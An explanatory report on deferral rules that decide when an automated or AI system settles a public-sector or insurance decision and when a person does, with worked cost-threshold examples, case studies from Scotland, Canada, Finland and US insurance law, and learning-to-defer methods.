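# Deferral rules for AI decisions: how they are designed, whether people follow them, and who is accountable

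## What a deferral rule is and what it is meant to achieve

A deferral rule sets out which cases an AI system may decide and which go to a person, or when a person should follow the system and when they should use their own judgement. Benefits agencies, tax offices and immigration departments already work under such rules, some with AI and some with much simpler software.

Decisions on Scottish Child Payment follow a simple deferral rule. The benefit reached 326,225 children at the end of March 2025, according to Social Security Scotland (2025), the agency that pays it. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, a computer checks a parent's application against the award criteria. If the application meets them, the parent gets the award with no human involvement. If it does not, a case worker assesses it by hand. The agency automates only decisions that favour the applicant, so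 nobody is refused by the computer alone.

The case worker is the reviewer, who decides the cases that the rule sends to a human. If the computer settles 700 of 1,000 applications, its coverage is 70% and the deferral rate is 30%. Sending only some cases to a person, depending on features of the case, is called selective deferral. In Scotland the feature is whether the application meets the criteria. Elsewhere it may be the system's confidence in its answer, or how much is at stake.

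The Scottish agency describes a check against criteria and does not mention AI. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does similar sorting with rules that come partly from machine learning. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool for visitor record applications that approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends the rest to officers, who approve most of those too. The tool never refuses anyone. An officer still does the security and criminal checks in every case and makes the final decision.

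### Who hands over to whom

In both countries the system hands cases to a person. Deferral can also go the other way, with a person handling the case from the start under a rule for when to accept the system's answer. A benefits office might tell its case workers to accept the system's estimate of a claimant's income if the claimant is an employee, but to work out the figure themselves if the claimant is self-employed.

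An override is a case worker's departure from what the system recommends or what the rule presumes. Adherence is the degree to which people do what the rule requires. If the rule tells case workers not to accept the system's figure for a self-employed claimant, one who rejects the figure overrides the system but follows the rule, while one who accepts it breaks the rule without overriding the system. An office therefore can't measure adherence by counting only overrides.

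Permission to override an algorithm is not a deferral rule without guidance on when to use it. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had authority to change the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The advisers had no clear guidelines on when to change a result, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

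### Routing by software and instructions to staff

In the Scottish system, software applies the deferral rule and routes each application. Staff cannot depart from the rule in individual cases, so identical applications take the same path whoever is on duty.

An instruction to staff is a deferral rule that people must carry out, such as the income rule above. That rule works only if each case worker remembers it, notices that a claim falls under it, and complies. A case worker may follow it in the morning but forget it by late afternoon, or ignore it because they think it is a bad rule. Only instructions to staff allow this inconsistency, and people do depart from them.

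Software that applies a rule consistently can still be unfair, because the rule itself may be bad. Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine-learning model to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud, and therefore whose cases got human attention. The agency stopped using it after journalists reported that it flagged some groups disproportionately and the data protection authority stepped in, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

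Many offices combine both forms. In Canada, software routes visitor record applications, but the officer who makes the final decision can overturn its finding on eligibility. Any guidance the department gives officers on when to overturn a finding is an instruction to staff.

### What selective deferral is not

Under full automation, no case reaches a person, and coverage is 100%. The obvious weakness is in cases the designers did not foresee. The EDPS points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a mechanism for handing the case to a person.

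At the other extreme, a person approves every output. Coverage is then nominally zero, but it may in effect be much higher because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS considers a decision to be in effect automated when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

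A third arrangement is advice that a person may use freely. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* describes a tool called "online medical matching" that helps staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions decide claims for a sickness benefit. The department insists that staff do not "simply accept the result". Adherence cannot be measured in this arrangement because there is no rule to follow.

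*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why AI advice may do harm even though a person can ignore it. Suppose a case worker has read a medical report, and the system's score rests partly on the same report. The case worker mistakes the score for an independent second opinion and so counts the report twice. In the model, a person who shares a moderate amount of evidence with a weak AI decides better without seeing its output.

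### Coverage and calibration in numbers

Real coverage can be low. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, software settled 12.61% of income tax cases without a person in 2022 and 15.93% in 2024, according to the state Finance Ministry's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The share reached 18% in 2025, according to a government answer to the state parliament (Landtag), so the deferral rate was 82%. A risk-management system sorts the cases, and the government states that the sorting involves no AI.

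If a system attaches a probability to each case, the rule's author needs to know whether the system is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if a calibrated system gives each of a large group of claims an 80% chance of qualifying, about 80% of them do qualify.

Suppose an office has 1,000 claims a month and a calibrated system, and its case workers decide correctly nine times out of ten on both easy and hard claims.

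| Stated chance that the claim qualifies | Claims | Errors if the system awards them all | Errors if case workers decide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 20 |

The office makes 170 errors if the system awards every claim and 100 if case workers decide them all. If the system awards only the 98% group and case workers decide the rest, the total falls to 60, at a coverage of 50%. Letting the system award the 80% group as well raises coverage to 80% and leaves case workers with 200 files instead of 500, but errors rise to 90. Which groups the system should award depends on how serious each kind of error is.

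The gain comes entirely from knowing something about the individual claim. An office that knew only the averages, 83% right for the system and 90% for the staff, would give every claim to the staff and make 100 errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites earlier work on "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a combination of human and AI generally cannot beat both of them if it uses only their overall accuracy.

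The system may be overconfident. If only 450 of the 500 claims marked 98% really qualify, the office makes 50 wrong awards in that group instead of 10, while its coverage figure stays the same. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that gave every claim an 83% chance would be perfectly calibrated here but useless for sorting claims.

The reviewers may also be weaker on hard cases than the table assumes. The idea of sending cases to people when the system's confidence is low dates to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, 2023). Leitão credits Madras and colleagues with the objection that people may do no better than the system on those cases. If the case workers got half of the bottom group wrong, handing it to them would gain nothing. A family of methods called learning to defer tries to address this by training a model both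 to make predictions and to determine when an expert should take over.

The Canadian department uses past files to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar file. A tool calibrated this way counts as right when it matches officers' past decisions, including any mistakes they made regularly.

### Accountability, and what a written rule could add

People often call an official "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens calls this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can be held to account. The second sense is the relevant one for a deferral rule.

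In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, describes accountability as involving an actor, who may be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, ranging from fines to bad publicity. These need not follow, but without the possibility of them the actor is only supplying information. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

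When a Scottish case worker refuses a claim, the case worker can answer to a manager, and the agency can answer to outside bodies. No official has decided the case when the computer makes an award. The computer cannot be held accountable, since it has no duty to justify anything and faces no consequences, so the accountable party has to be the agency or the people who wrote and approved the criteria.

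A written deferral rule could give the forum a standard, set in advance, for judging what happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says that accountability involves "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct". Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed standards that already exist. An auditor can use a deferral rule to check whether a claim should have gone to a case worker, whether it did, and whether the rule allowed any later override, rather than having to rely almost entirely on how the case turned out.

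A deferral rule could also protect staff. The EDPS observes that operators sometimes avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right. A case worker who can point to a rule can defend the override even if that happens. In its later checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight to be clearly defined and properly documented in all cases.

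However, the people or bodies that hold a decision-maker to account must be able to see the rule. Canada's immigration department keeps its tools' rules internal to prevent fraud. Its managers can check officers' work against the rules, but a refused applicant cannot cite them. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, publishes a list of the decisions it automates. It also tells the recipient of each automated decision that it was automated and how to appeal.

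### Aims that pull apart

An office may want a deferral rule to make decisions more accurate, save work, treat similar cases alike, or keep in place a person who can be questioned. The Scottish rule serves all four aims to some extent, but not equally.

Saving work is usually the aim that agencies can measure. Automation in the UK benefits system has handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, according to figures quoted in the barristers' magazine Counsel. That is between four and five minutes a claim. In Canada, officials reported that simple visitor visa files went through the eligibility check 87% faster with the department's system, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

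Scotland could save more work by also automating refusals, as Kela does in some cases. Kela can automatically deny social assistance when the customer has not sent in bank statements and nothing else prevents automated processing. Scotland instead pays for case workers' time, which means a person is responsible for every refusal of Scottish Child Payment.

The Scottish choice also affects which errors go uncorrected. Case workers review the families the computer finds ineligible but not those it finds eligible, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be overpayments. That is probably the better way to err with a children's benefit, but it treats wrongful refusals as more serious than wrongful awards. An office that cared only about total accuracy might also check a sample of the awards.

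Equal treatment is harder to achieve. Applications that pass the computer's check all get the same answer by the same route, but a family with an equally good claim and unusual records may have to wait for a case worker, and the outcome may depend on which case worker they get. If unusual records are more common in some groups, those groups will face more delays and more inconsistent decisions. The research poster for *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that deferral systems designed without regard to fairness have made unfairness worse.

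A human signature also doesn't ensure that anyone can answer for the whole decision. Canada sorts visitor visa applications by risk before officers open them. An officer makes every refusal and can be asked about it, but no one answers for the step that puts an application in the slower pile. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the government's published assessment of the system with applicants' discussions on Reddit, and found applicants trying to work out how decisions were made from one another's results. The department says that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But the immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media, for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that applicants have no formal way to challenge the sorting itself.

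## Choosing which decisions may be automated

Whoever writes a deferral rule has to choose which classes of decision the system may make at all before setting the confidence level required in individual cases. A benefits office might let the system award claims but not refuse them, or update addresses but not make findings of fraud. If the rule reserves fraud findings for people, the system has to pass the file to a person even when it puts the probability of fraud at 99%.

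Five factors affect whether a decision may be automated: how accurate the system is compared with the alternative, how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether people disagree about the right answer, and whether the person affected has a claim to be heard.

### Comparative accuracy

An automated system has to make better decisions than whatever would be used in its place, which may itself be poor. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) discusses Novissi, a programme in Togo that ranked households by their mobile-phone data to reach the poorest 29%. In rural areas, the ranking missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. A proxy means test, which estimates poverty from a household's observable characteristics, would have missed about 37%, but Togo lacked the registry needed to run one. The realistic alternative was to select households by area, which would have missed 55 to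 67%. The phone data was therefore slightly more accurate than the available alternative, despite its high error rate, though accuracy is only one consideration.

Whoever writes a deferral rule needs performance figures for each class of case, for both the system and its realistic replacement. Those figures depend on how performance is measured. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, evaluated a content-moderation model there in two ways. The model scored 45.7% on F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, when its decisions were compared with human moderators' past decisions. A second model then checked each decision against the written rules and rated 92.3% of them defensible. Many of the apparent errors arose because moderators had applied unwritten norms, or because the rules allowed either answer.

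An office has to decide whether its staff's unwritten habits are knowledge the system lacks or inconsistency worth removing, so neither figure on its own can be called "the accuracy".

### Deferring to a more accurate system

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term AI preemptionism for the view that when a system is a reliable authority in its field, its output should replace the user's own reasons, not just add to them. The main support for this view is the track-record argument. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and a doctor 85 times, a doctor who mixes in personal judgement will sometimes depart from the system, and on average those departures will make the results worse.

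Lange raises three objections that are familiar from debates about human experts and that Lange thinks are worse with AI. The system's output may not account for something the user knows, but its record of success tempts people to assume that it does. People who rely on a bad authority can also lose the ability to notice that it is bad, and a system whose output shows no hesitation gives them few clues. Finally, a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up one set of reasons without getting another, and so does not understand the diagnosis.

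Lange's answer is to drop preemptionism for a "total evidence" view, on which the output is a weighty reason among others. Users defer by default, but hold back or reconsider in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

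Lange argues that continuing to check an AI system's reliability addresses the worry that people will treat it as infallible, and being free to stop deferring to it addresses the worry that deference will become entrenched. Users also keep their understanding and skills because they continue to consider their own reasons.

The weak point is the exception for reasons the system didn't take into account. Users of an opaque system can't easily tell what it takes into account. The track-record argument also applies to exceptions, which help only if the doctor is right more often than the system when the doctor invokes them, and that has to be established empirically.

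An office writing a deferral rule can check in advance whether a class of cases falls within the field where the system was validated and whether the system has shown bias there. The other items on the list, disagreement from another expert and a fact the system missed, turn up only in individual files, so staff need instructions for handling them. Lange thought in 2025 that few systems qualified for deference, because a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to detect trouble. Models have improved since then, but they still need those reliability checks.

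### Stakes and reversibility

Nowak would let technology change aid work fastest where a mistake leads to a wasted trip, and slowly where it leaves a person without aid. A deferral rule based on this principle would weigh the seriousness of each possible outcome separately, since a wrong refusal and a wrong award in the same programme can differ greatly in how much harm they do.

Even when the stakes are high, an automatic decision can be better than a human one, because people take longer to decide. Donated kidneys, for example, deteriorate while organisations look for a recipient. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were not transplanted. A rule that sent every kidney decision to a committee could lose organs that a quick automatic decision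 would have saved.

An error does less harm if the decision can be reversed in time. New Canadian Media reports that Canada's immigration department rated the effects of its visa triage as moderate and reversible at most. But in the Reddit discussions that Das and colleagues analysed, applicants described delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, and a later approval cannot undo harm such as a missed wedding.

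A right of appeal is also a poor reason to automate refusals of medical care if the appeal takes longer than the patient can wait. Patients suing the insurer UnitedHealthcare allege that it used an error-prone AI model to deny care to elderly people. In February 2025 a federal court let part of the case proceed and excused the patients from first completing the Medicare appeals process because many might suffer irreparable harm, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

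### Contested values

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer against which to judge a system's accuracy. Nowak makes this point about scarce aid, where real data on people's preferences don't come with correct answers. A model fitted to judgements from many cultures may average them into a rule that none of those cultures holds. A person or public body should therefore settle the question of value openly, and the system may then apply the answer.

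O'Herlihy and Català turn the idea into a test for Reddit, where each community has its own rules. The test approves automation for whole communities instead of single posts. The checking model grades each decision as clearly supported by the rules, plausibly supported or unsupported, and records whether the rules could also have supported the opposite decision. A community passes if it has at least 25 graded decisions, at least 90% of them are clearly or plausibly supported, and the rules could have supported the opposite decision in no more than 15% of them. Human moderators handle the communities that fail.

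On 109,186 past decisions from 270 communities, the gate would have automated 78.6%. Unsupported decisions made up 5.66% of the total but only 2.72% of those the gate would have automated. That is a fall of about half, although the paper's headline figure is 64.9%. Most of the gate's effect came from its limit on ambiguity. In 65 communities, an average of 92.2% of the model's decisions had support in the rules, but 23% could have gone either way. A test of correctness alone would have allowed automation in many of those communities.

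One limit of the gate is that a pass covers every post in a community, including unusual ones that nobody foresaw. Another is that the minimum of 25 decisions is so small that a single decision can change the result, since three ambiguous decisions out of 25 pass the 15% limit and four fail it. Reddit has not used the gate on live posts.

### The claim to be heard

Someone who loses a benefit or a visa may want to explain their side to a person who can change the decision, and to get an answer. Their claim to this holds even if the system is never wrong. Nowak wants the final decision to stay with a human whom people can ask "why?".

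The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), on AI in health insurance, opens with two reasons why only clinicians should deny care. The first is that AI systems cannot comprehend things like trauma, grief and hope. The second is that denials should come from clinicians "who are accountable for these decisions". Better AI might weaken the first reason, but it would not affect the second, because a more capable system would still face no consequences for its decisions.

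The rule should therefore name a person for each adverse decision and give that person the authority and time to reach a different result. That person must also address the individual case. Canada's Supreme Court requires administrative decisions to be transparent, intelligible and responsive to the evidence. Cassandra Fultz, who represents visa applicants, told New Canadian Media that refusals routinely include a stock sentence about the purpose of travel but don't mention the evidence submitted.

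### Systems that may grant but never refuse

People rarely ask for a hearing about a decision in their favour, and a wrong refusal often harms the individual more than a wrong award harms the office. These points support an asymmetric rule like the one used for Scottish Child Payment, where the system may grant a claim but must send every possible refusal to a person.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) bars all its automated systems from even recommending a refusal to an officer, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). It also gives software less authority to approve applications when machine learning helped produce the rules. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software gives final approval to some applications for electronic travel authorisations and the emergency programme for Ukrainians, using only rules that officers wrote.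 For visitor visas, where machine learning helped produce the rules, software can approve only eligibility, and an officer completes the processing.

American states have been writing the asymmetry between approvals and denials into insurance law. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing certain treatment. The Kansas Legislative Research Department reports that, in a 2025 survey of 93 insurers, 68% of those selling individual major medical cover used or were exploring AI to approve such requests, and 12% to deny them. The laws mostly limit the use of AI for denials, which insurers have been slower to adopt.

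State laws differ in how far they let AI take part in denying care. *California SB 1120* (2024) allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care. Under Texas's stricter law, an automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as quoted by the American Medical Association. From January 2027, Colorado expressly allows AI to speed up approvals but requires a clinician to review and approve each denial based on medical necessity. Georgia will let AI take part in decisions from the same date, but a qualified person must act before an adverse one reaches the patient, according to the National Law Review. Washington's law, in force since June 2026, also requires reviewers to examine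 the patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendation and individual circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counts seven new state laws this year.

A ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial still lets an insurer have the system draft the denial and a clinician sign it. The Texas wording prevents this, but it also keeps AI out of the reasoning where it might help the clinician. Nebraska's list of verbs is worth copying in any field, because a rule that reserves only outright refusals for people still allows the system to cut an award in half or delay it indefinitely.

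### The people left in the human queue

Under an asymmetric rule, the worst the system can do is fail to approve someone. Critics argue that this can still hurt people, most obviously through delay. Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients complained of errors and red tape in Medicare's trial of AI for pre-approving some services.

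Automatic approval can shorten or lengthen waits, depending on what the office does with the time it saves. Suppose an office receives 1,000 visa files a month, of which 700 are routine and take an officer 10 minutes each, and 300 are complex and take 40. The work comes to 19,000 minutes, which is just what its officers can handle. If software approves the routine files and every officer stays, they have 19,000 minutes for the remaining 12,000 minutes of work, and waits shrink. If the office cuts staff by 70% to match the drop in files, officers have only 5,700 minutes for the same work, and the backlog grows every month. IRCC states that its tools free officers for complex cases and that its staffing reductions are unrelated to AI. It reported faster processing for simple files, but that does not show how long other applicants waited.

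Officers' suspicion of files that the software flags or does not approve is harder to deal with. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk. IRCC trains its officers that a lack of automatic approval is no reason to refuse, and it does not directly show them the output of its fraud-pattern tool. Training can't fully solve the problem, because files without automatic approval can be more likely to deserve refusal. If 100 of 1,000 files deserve refusal and the software correctly approves 700 others, a third of the remaining 300 deserve refusal, compared with a tenth of the original 1,000. Officers may wrongly let this higher rate influence how they judge each file.

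The mix of people in the queue may also be unfair. Where approval rules come from past officer decisions, as in IRCC's pilot with visitor visas from China, a group that officers used to approve too rarely will be overrepresented among those waiting for the same officers. In 2022 a parliamentary committee found that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates in a different programme, study permits, for French-speaking Africans. IRCC reviews its rules for bias before using them, but according to New Canadian Media, no comparable independent review has examined the triage system.

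The asymmetric rule is still defensible despite these objections, but it needs added conditions. An office should publish waiting times and refusal rates for the human queue, broken down by group. It could also send officers an unmarked random sample of routine files, so that officers can infer less about a file from the fact that it reached them.

When aid is scarce, a low ranking can have the same effect as a rejection. AllotNet, Nowak's system for humanitarian aid, ranks households and plans within a budget, while a person sets the weights, vetoes choices and can ask for reasons. The system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. Yet the UN's humanitarian overview for 2026 counts 239 million people in need, and its core plan covers 87 million. A family ranked far below the point where the money runs out gets nothing, even though no machine rejected it,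 so people need to review the ranking itself and the families just below the cut-off. AllotNet has not yet been trained on real data, so the quality of its rankings is unknown.

### Auditing learned rules: the kidney study

Kidneys are scarce in the same way. An American organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to patients in the order of a ranked list. If it expects so many refusals that the kidney will spoil, it may skip some patients and offer it to someone lower down, which denies those skipped the chance to accept it.

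Pollack and colleagues trained models on records from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025 to estimate the chance, *p*, that one of the first 100 patients on the list would accept a given kidney. They assigned a penalty of 1 to wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence and a penalty of β to wrongly moving it out of sequence. The average penalty is 1 − *p* for keeping it and β*p* for moving it, so moving is better when *p* is below 1/(1 + β). They chose β = 0.5, so their rule moves a kidney when *p* is below two-thirds. The choice of 0.5 can't be confirmed from transplant records, because it is a value judgement about how bad it is to break the queue compared with wasting a kidney.

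Two models made of readable if-then rules settled 20,181 of 21,574 test kidneys, leaving 1,393 too uncertain or disputed to settle. The researchers did not stop there, since past decisions record what people did and not what they should have done. They had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the 113 rules behind the settled cases with published evidence. The agent chose 18 research papers, a monitoring report and a clinical guidance document, and gave each rule one of three verdicts:

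| Verdict | Meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Keep the learned action | 62 |
| Defer | Ask a physician, because the evidence is mixed | 43 |
| Deviate | Consider the opposite action | 8 |

One "deviate" rule covers kidneys that score well on a standard quality index but come from donors with very high creatinine, a sign of acute kidney injury. Transplant teams tended to decline these kidneys, so the model learned to move them out of sequence. The agent proposed keeping them in sequence, citing recent studies in which the injury did not necessarily shorten the transplant's life.

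After the audit, 17,471 kidneys, or 81.0% of the test set, remained eligible for automation. This figure is best read as an upper limit, because the instructions encouraged the agent to give "decide" and "deviate" verdicts freely and set no standard for rating evidence. The agent devised its own criteria and applied them to many rules in groups. The researchers had also told it to prioritize acute kidney injury, which probably explains why six of the eight "deviate" verdicts concern that condition. Clinicians have not yet validated the verdicts.

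A reversal may also fail in practice, because a deferral rule can correct the system's imitation of surgeons' past habit of declining injured kidneys but can't change the habit. Keeping an injured kidney in sequence helps only if surgeons start accepting such kidneys. Otherwise, it spoils while they decline it.

The method is still useful, because an expert can read 113 rules but not 21,574 files. The agent generally accepted rules that kept a kidney in sequence, but it usually rejected rules that jumped the queue unless they included signs of a poor-quality organ. Following the queue is the natural default for a scarce good, and departures from it need stronger justification.

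### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

An office could instead tell staff to use the system "where appropriate". Legal scholars call this kind of instruction a standard, as opposed to a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers who set a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit decide before anyone drives which speeds are illegal, whereas under a ban on driving at excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit similar cases that come up often, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

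"Send every claim with self-employed income to a case worker" is a rule. Claimants and staff can predict what it requires, and an auditor can check compliance from the file. "Send claims that need human judgement to a case worker" is a standard, which two honest case workers may apply differently without either clearly breaching it.

Rules fit some cases badly. If a rule sends self-employed claimants to a human reviewer, a claimant with one simple invoice waits unnecessarily, while an employee with an unusual pay arrangement gets no review. Rules learned from data can fit badly in stranger ways. One pattern in the kidney models depended on whether the donor was under 65 centimetres tall, when the medically relevant fact may be that the donor was an infant. Kaplow points out that rule-makers can make rules less crude by adding exceptions, but every exception takes effort to write and to learn.

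O'Herlihy and Català measured how much adding detail to rules reduces ambiguity. They checked the same 37,286 decisions from one large Reddit community, r/AskReddit, against three versions of its rules. With headings alone, the rules allowed either outcome in 18.2% of decisions. Adding short descriptions and examples cut that to 8.8%, and using the full text, with its exceptions and edge cases, cut it only slightly further, to 7.4%. They also defend some vagueness, because very specific rules create loopholes and principles can cover situations that nobody foresaw.

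An office can use both a fixed list and an open-ended standard if staff may use the standard only to take cases away from the system. The list states which classes of case the system may decide, and the standard lets staff send any unusual case to a person instead. An auditor can then confirm from the records that the system decided nothing outside the list, however freely staff used their judgement to remove cases.

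## Setting the point at which a case goes to a person

Once an office has listed the kinds of decision the system may make, it has to choose how confident the system must be to settle a case itself. The office can pick a round number such as 90%, or calculate the figure from the costs of errors and reviews.

### From Chow's rule to the reviewer's own errors

C. K. Chow's 1970 rule compares two costs. Let *p* be the system's confidence, meaning the probability that its preferred answer is right. If a wrong decision costs *L*, letting the system decide costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. If handing the case over costs *c*, it should go to a person when

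(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong decision costs a benefits office £100, counting the harm to the claimant, and a review takes £4 of staff time. The cut-off is then a confidence of 1 − 4/100, or 96%. At 97% confidence, the expected cost of an error is £3, so a review isn't worth paying for. At 90%, the expected cost is £10, so a £4 review saves £6 if the reviewer gets the case right.

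On a yes-or-no question, the rule produces two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a handover counts as a fifth as bad as an error. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and hands over everything in between. The office needs to know only which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, since 88% and 96% both lead to a yes.

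The two cut-offs need not be symmetrical. If a wrong award costs £100, a wrong refusal £400 and a review £4, the system should award when the chance that the claimant qualifies is above 96%, but refuse only when it is below 1%. Review costs can also differ between cases, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate handover cost for each case. For a file that needs a translator and costs £12 to review, the cut-off for an award would be 88%.

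Each additional review tends to prevent fewer errors than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of the curve relating errors to handovers equals the threshold. In the benefits office, the system makes about 40 errors in 100 cases at 60% confidence, but about four in 100 cases just under the 96% cut-off.

Chow's fixed cost *c* leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. If reviewers get a share *e* of cases wrong, the average cost of a review is *c* + *e* × *L*, which replaces *c* in the rule.

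| Reviewers' error rate | Expected cost of a review | The system decides if its confidence is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £4 | 96% |
| 6% | £4 + £6 = £10 | 90% |
| 20% | £4 + £20 = £24 | 76% |

Suppose reviewers err in 6% of cases overall but in 20% of hard ones. If an office applied the 90% cut-off to hard cases, it would send a person a case on which the system was 80% confident, at an expected cost of £24, when leaving the case to the system would have an expected cost of £20. The office should therefore measure how often reviewers err on the kind of case they will receive, using something other than their own decisions to establish the right answer. It also has to repeat the measurement after the rule starts, because people may work differently when they see mostly hard cases.

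### When reviewers can take only 200 cases

Costs determine the cut-off only if there are enough reviewers. Suppose the office receives 1,000 cases a month and has time to review 200, and its reviewers make mistakes in 6% of cases, whatever the type.

| System's confidence | Cases | Expected cost per case if the system decides | Saving per case from a £10 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | £1 | −£9 |
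| 95% | 200 | £5 | −£5 |
| 85% | 200 | £15 | £5 |
| 70% | 120 | £30 | £20 |
| 55% | 80 | £45 | £35 |

A 90% cut-off would send 400 cases to people, but the office can review only 200. It therefore sends the 200 cases at 70% confidence or below, where a review saves most. The system decides the cases at 85% confidence, even though a reviewer would save £5 on each, so the total expected cost rises from £5,400 to £6,400 a month.

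Changing the costs now makes little difference to which cases get reviewed. If a wrong decision cost £200 instead of £100, the expected cost of a review would be £16 and the cost-based cut-off would rise to 92%, but the same 200 cases would go to people. Costs would matter again only if reviews became so expensive that fewer than 200 cases were worth reviewing. The costs are still useful for working out what more staff would be worth, since each extra review would save £5 after paying for the reviewer's time. Economists call this saving the shadow price of capacity.

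Ranking cases by the system's confidence works here because the reviewers are equally good at every kind of case. If they aren't, the office should rank cases by how much a review is expected to improve the decision. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) proved in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that when the number of reviews is capped, the best rule is to review the cases with the largest expected gain until the cap is reached. Suppose reviewers err in 6% of housing claims and 20% of claims from self-employed people. For a housing claim at 80% confidence, a review saves £20 − £10 = £10. For a self-employed claim at 70%, it saves £30 − £24 = £6. The housing claim should go first, although the system is more confident about it.

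Pugnana and colleagues also describe a situation in which no division of cases works well. The right answer depends on two facts, but the system has only one and the expert has only the other. The system and the expert are each right half the time, so any rule for dividing cases between them is also right half the time. A model given the expert's fact as an extra input would get every case right. For some cases, the office may do better to ask its staff for a missing fact than for a decision.

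### Learning to defer

The office in these examples has to work out where its reviewers are weak. In learning to defer, the model learns this during training. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method and showed that a rule with a fixed penalty for each handover is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same on every case. The paper gives the example of a skin-cancer model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence cut-off would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting these melanomas, the model should decide.

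Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second model as a stand-in for the human decision-maker. In one test they made the stand-in unreliable by flipping its predictions about younger defendants 30% of the time. The deferring model learned to pass fewer younger defendants and more older ones to the stand-in, and the best versions were more accurate than either the stand-in or an ordinary model alone. Real officials' weaknesses are unlikely to follow a recorded characteristic so closely. An office would also have to justify letting a defendant's age affect who decides the case.

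Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the method on a firmer mathematical footing. They use two functions: *h*(*x*) is the system's answer for case *x*, and *r*(*x*) is 0 if the system decides and 1 if a person does. With *y* as the right answer and *m* as the person's answer, training aims to minimise

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ].

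Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is the share of cases that end in a mistake, either by the system on cases it keeps or by the person on cases it hands over. The best possible rule hands over a case when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right. If reviews also have a cost, as in the earlier example, subtracting 4 points for the £4 review from the reviewers' 94% accuracy gives a cut-off of 90%.

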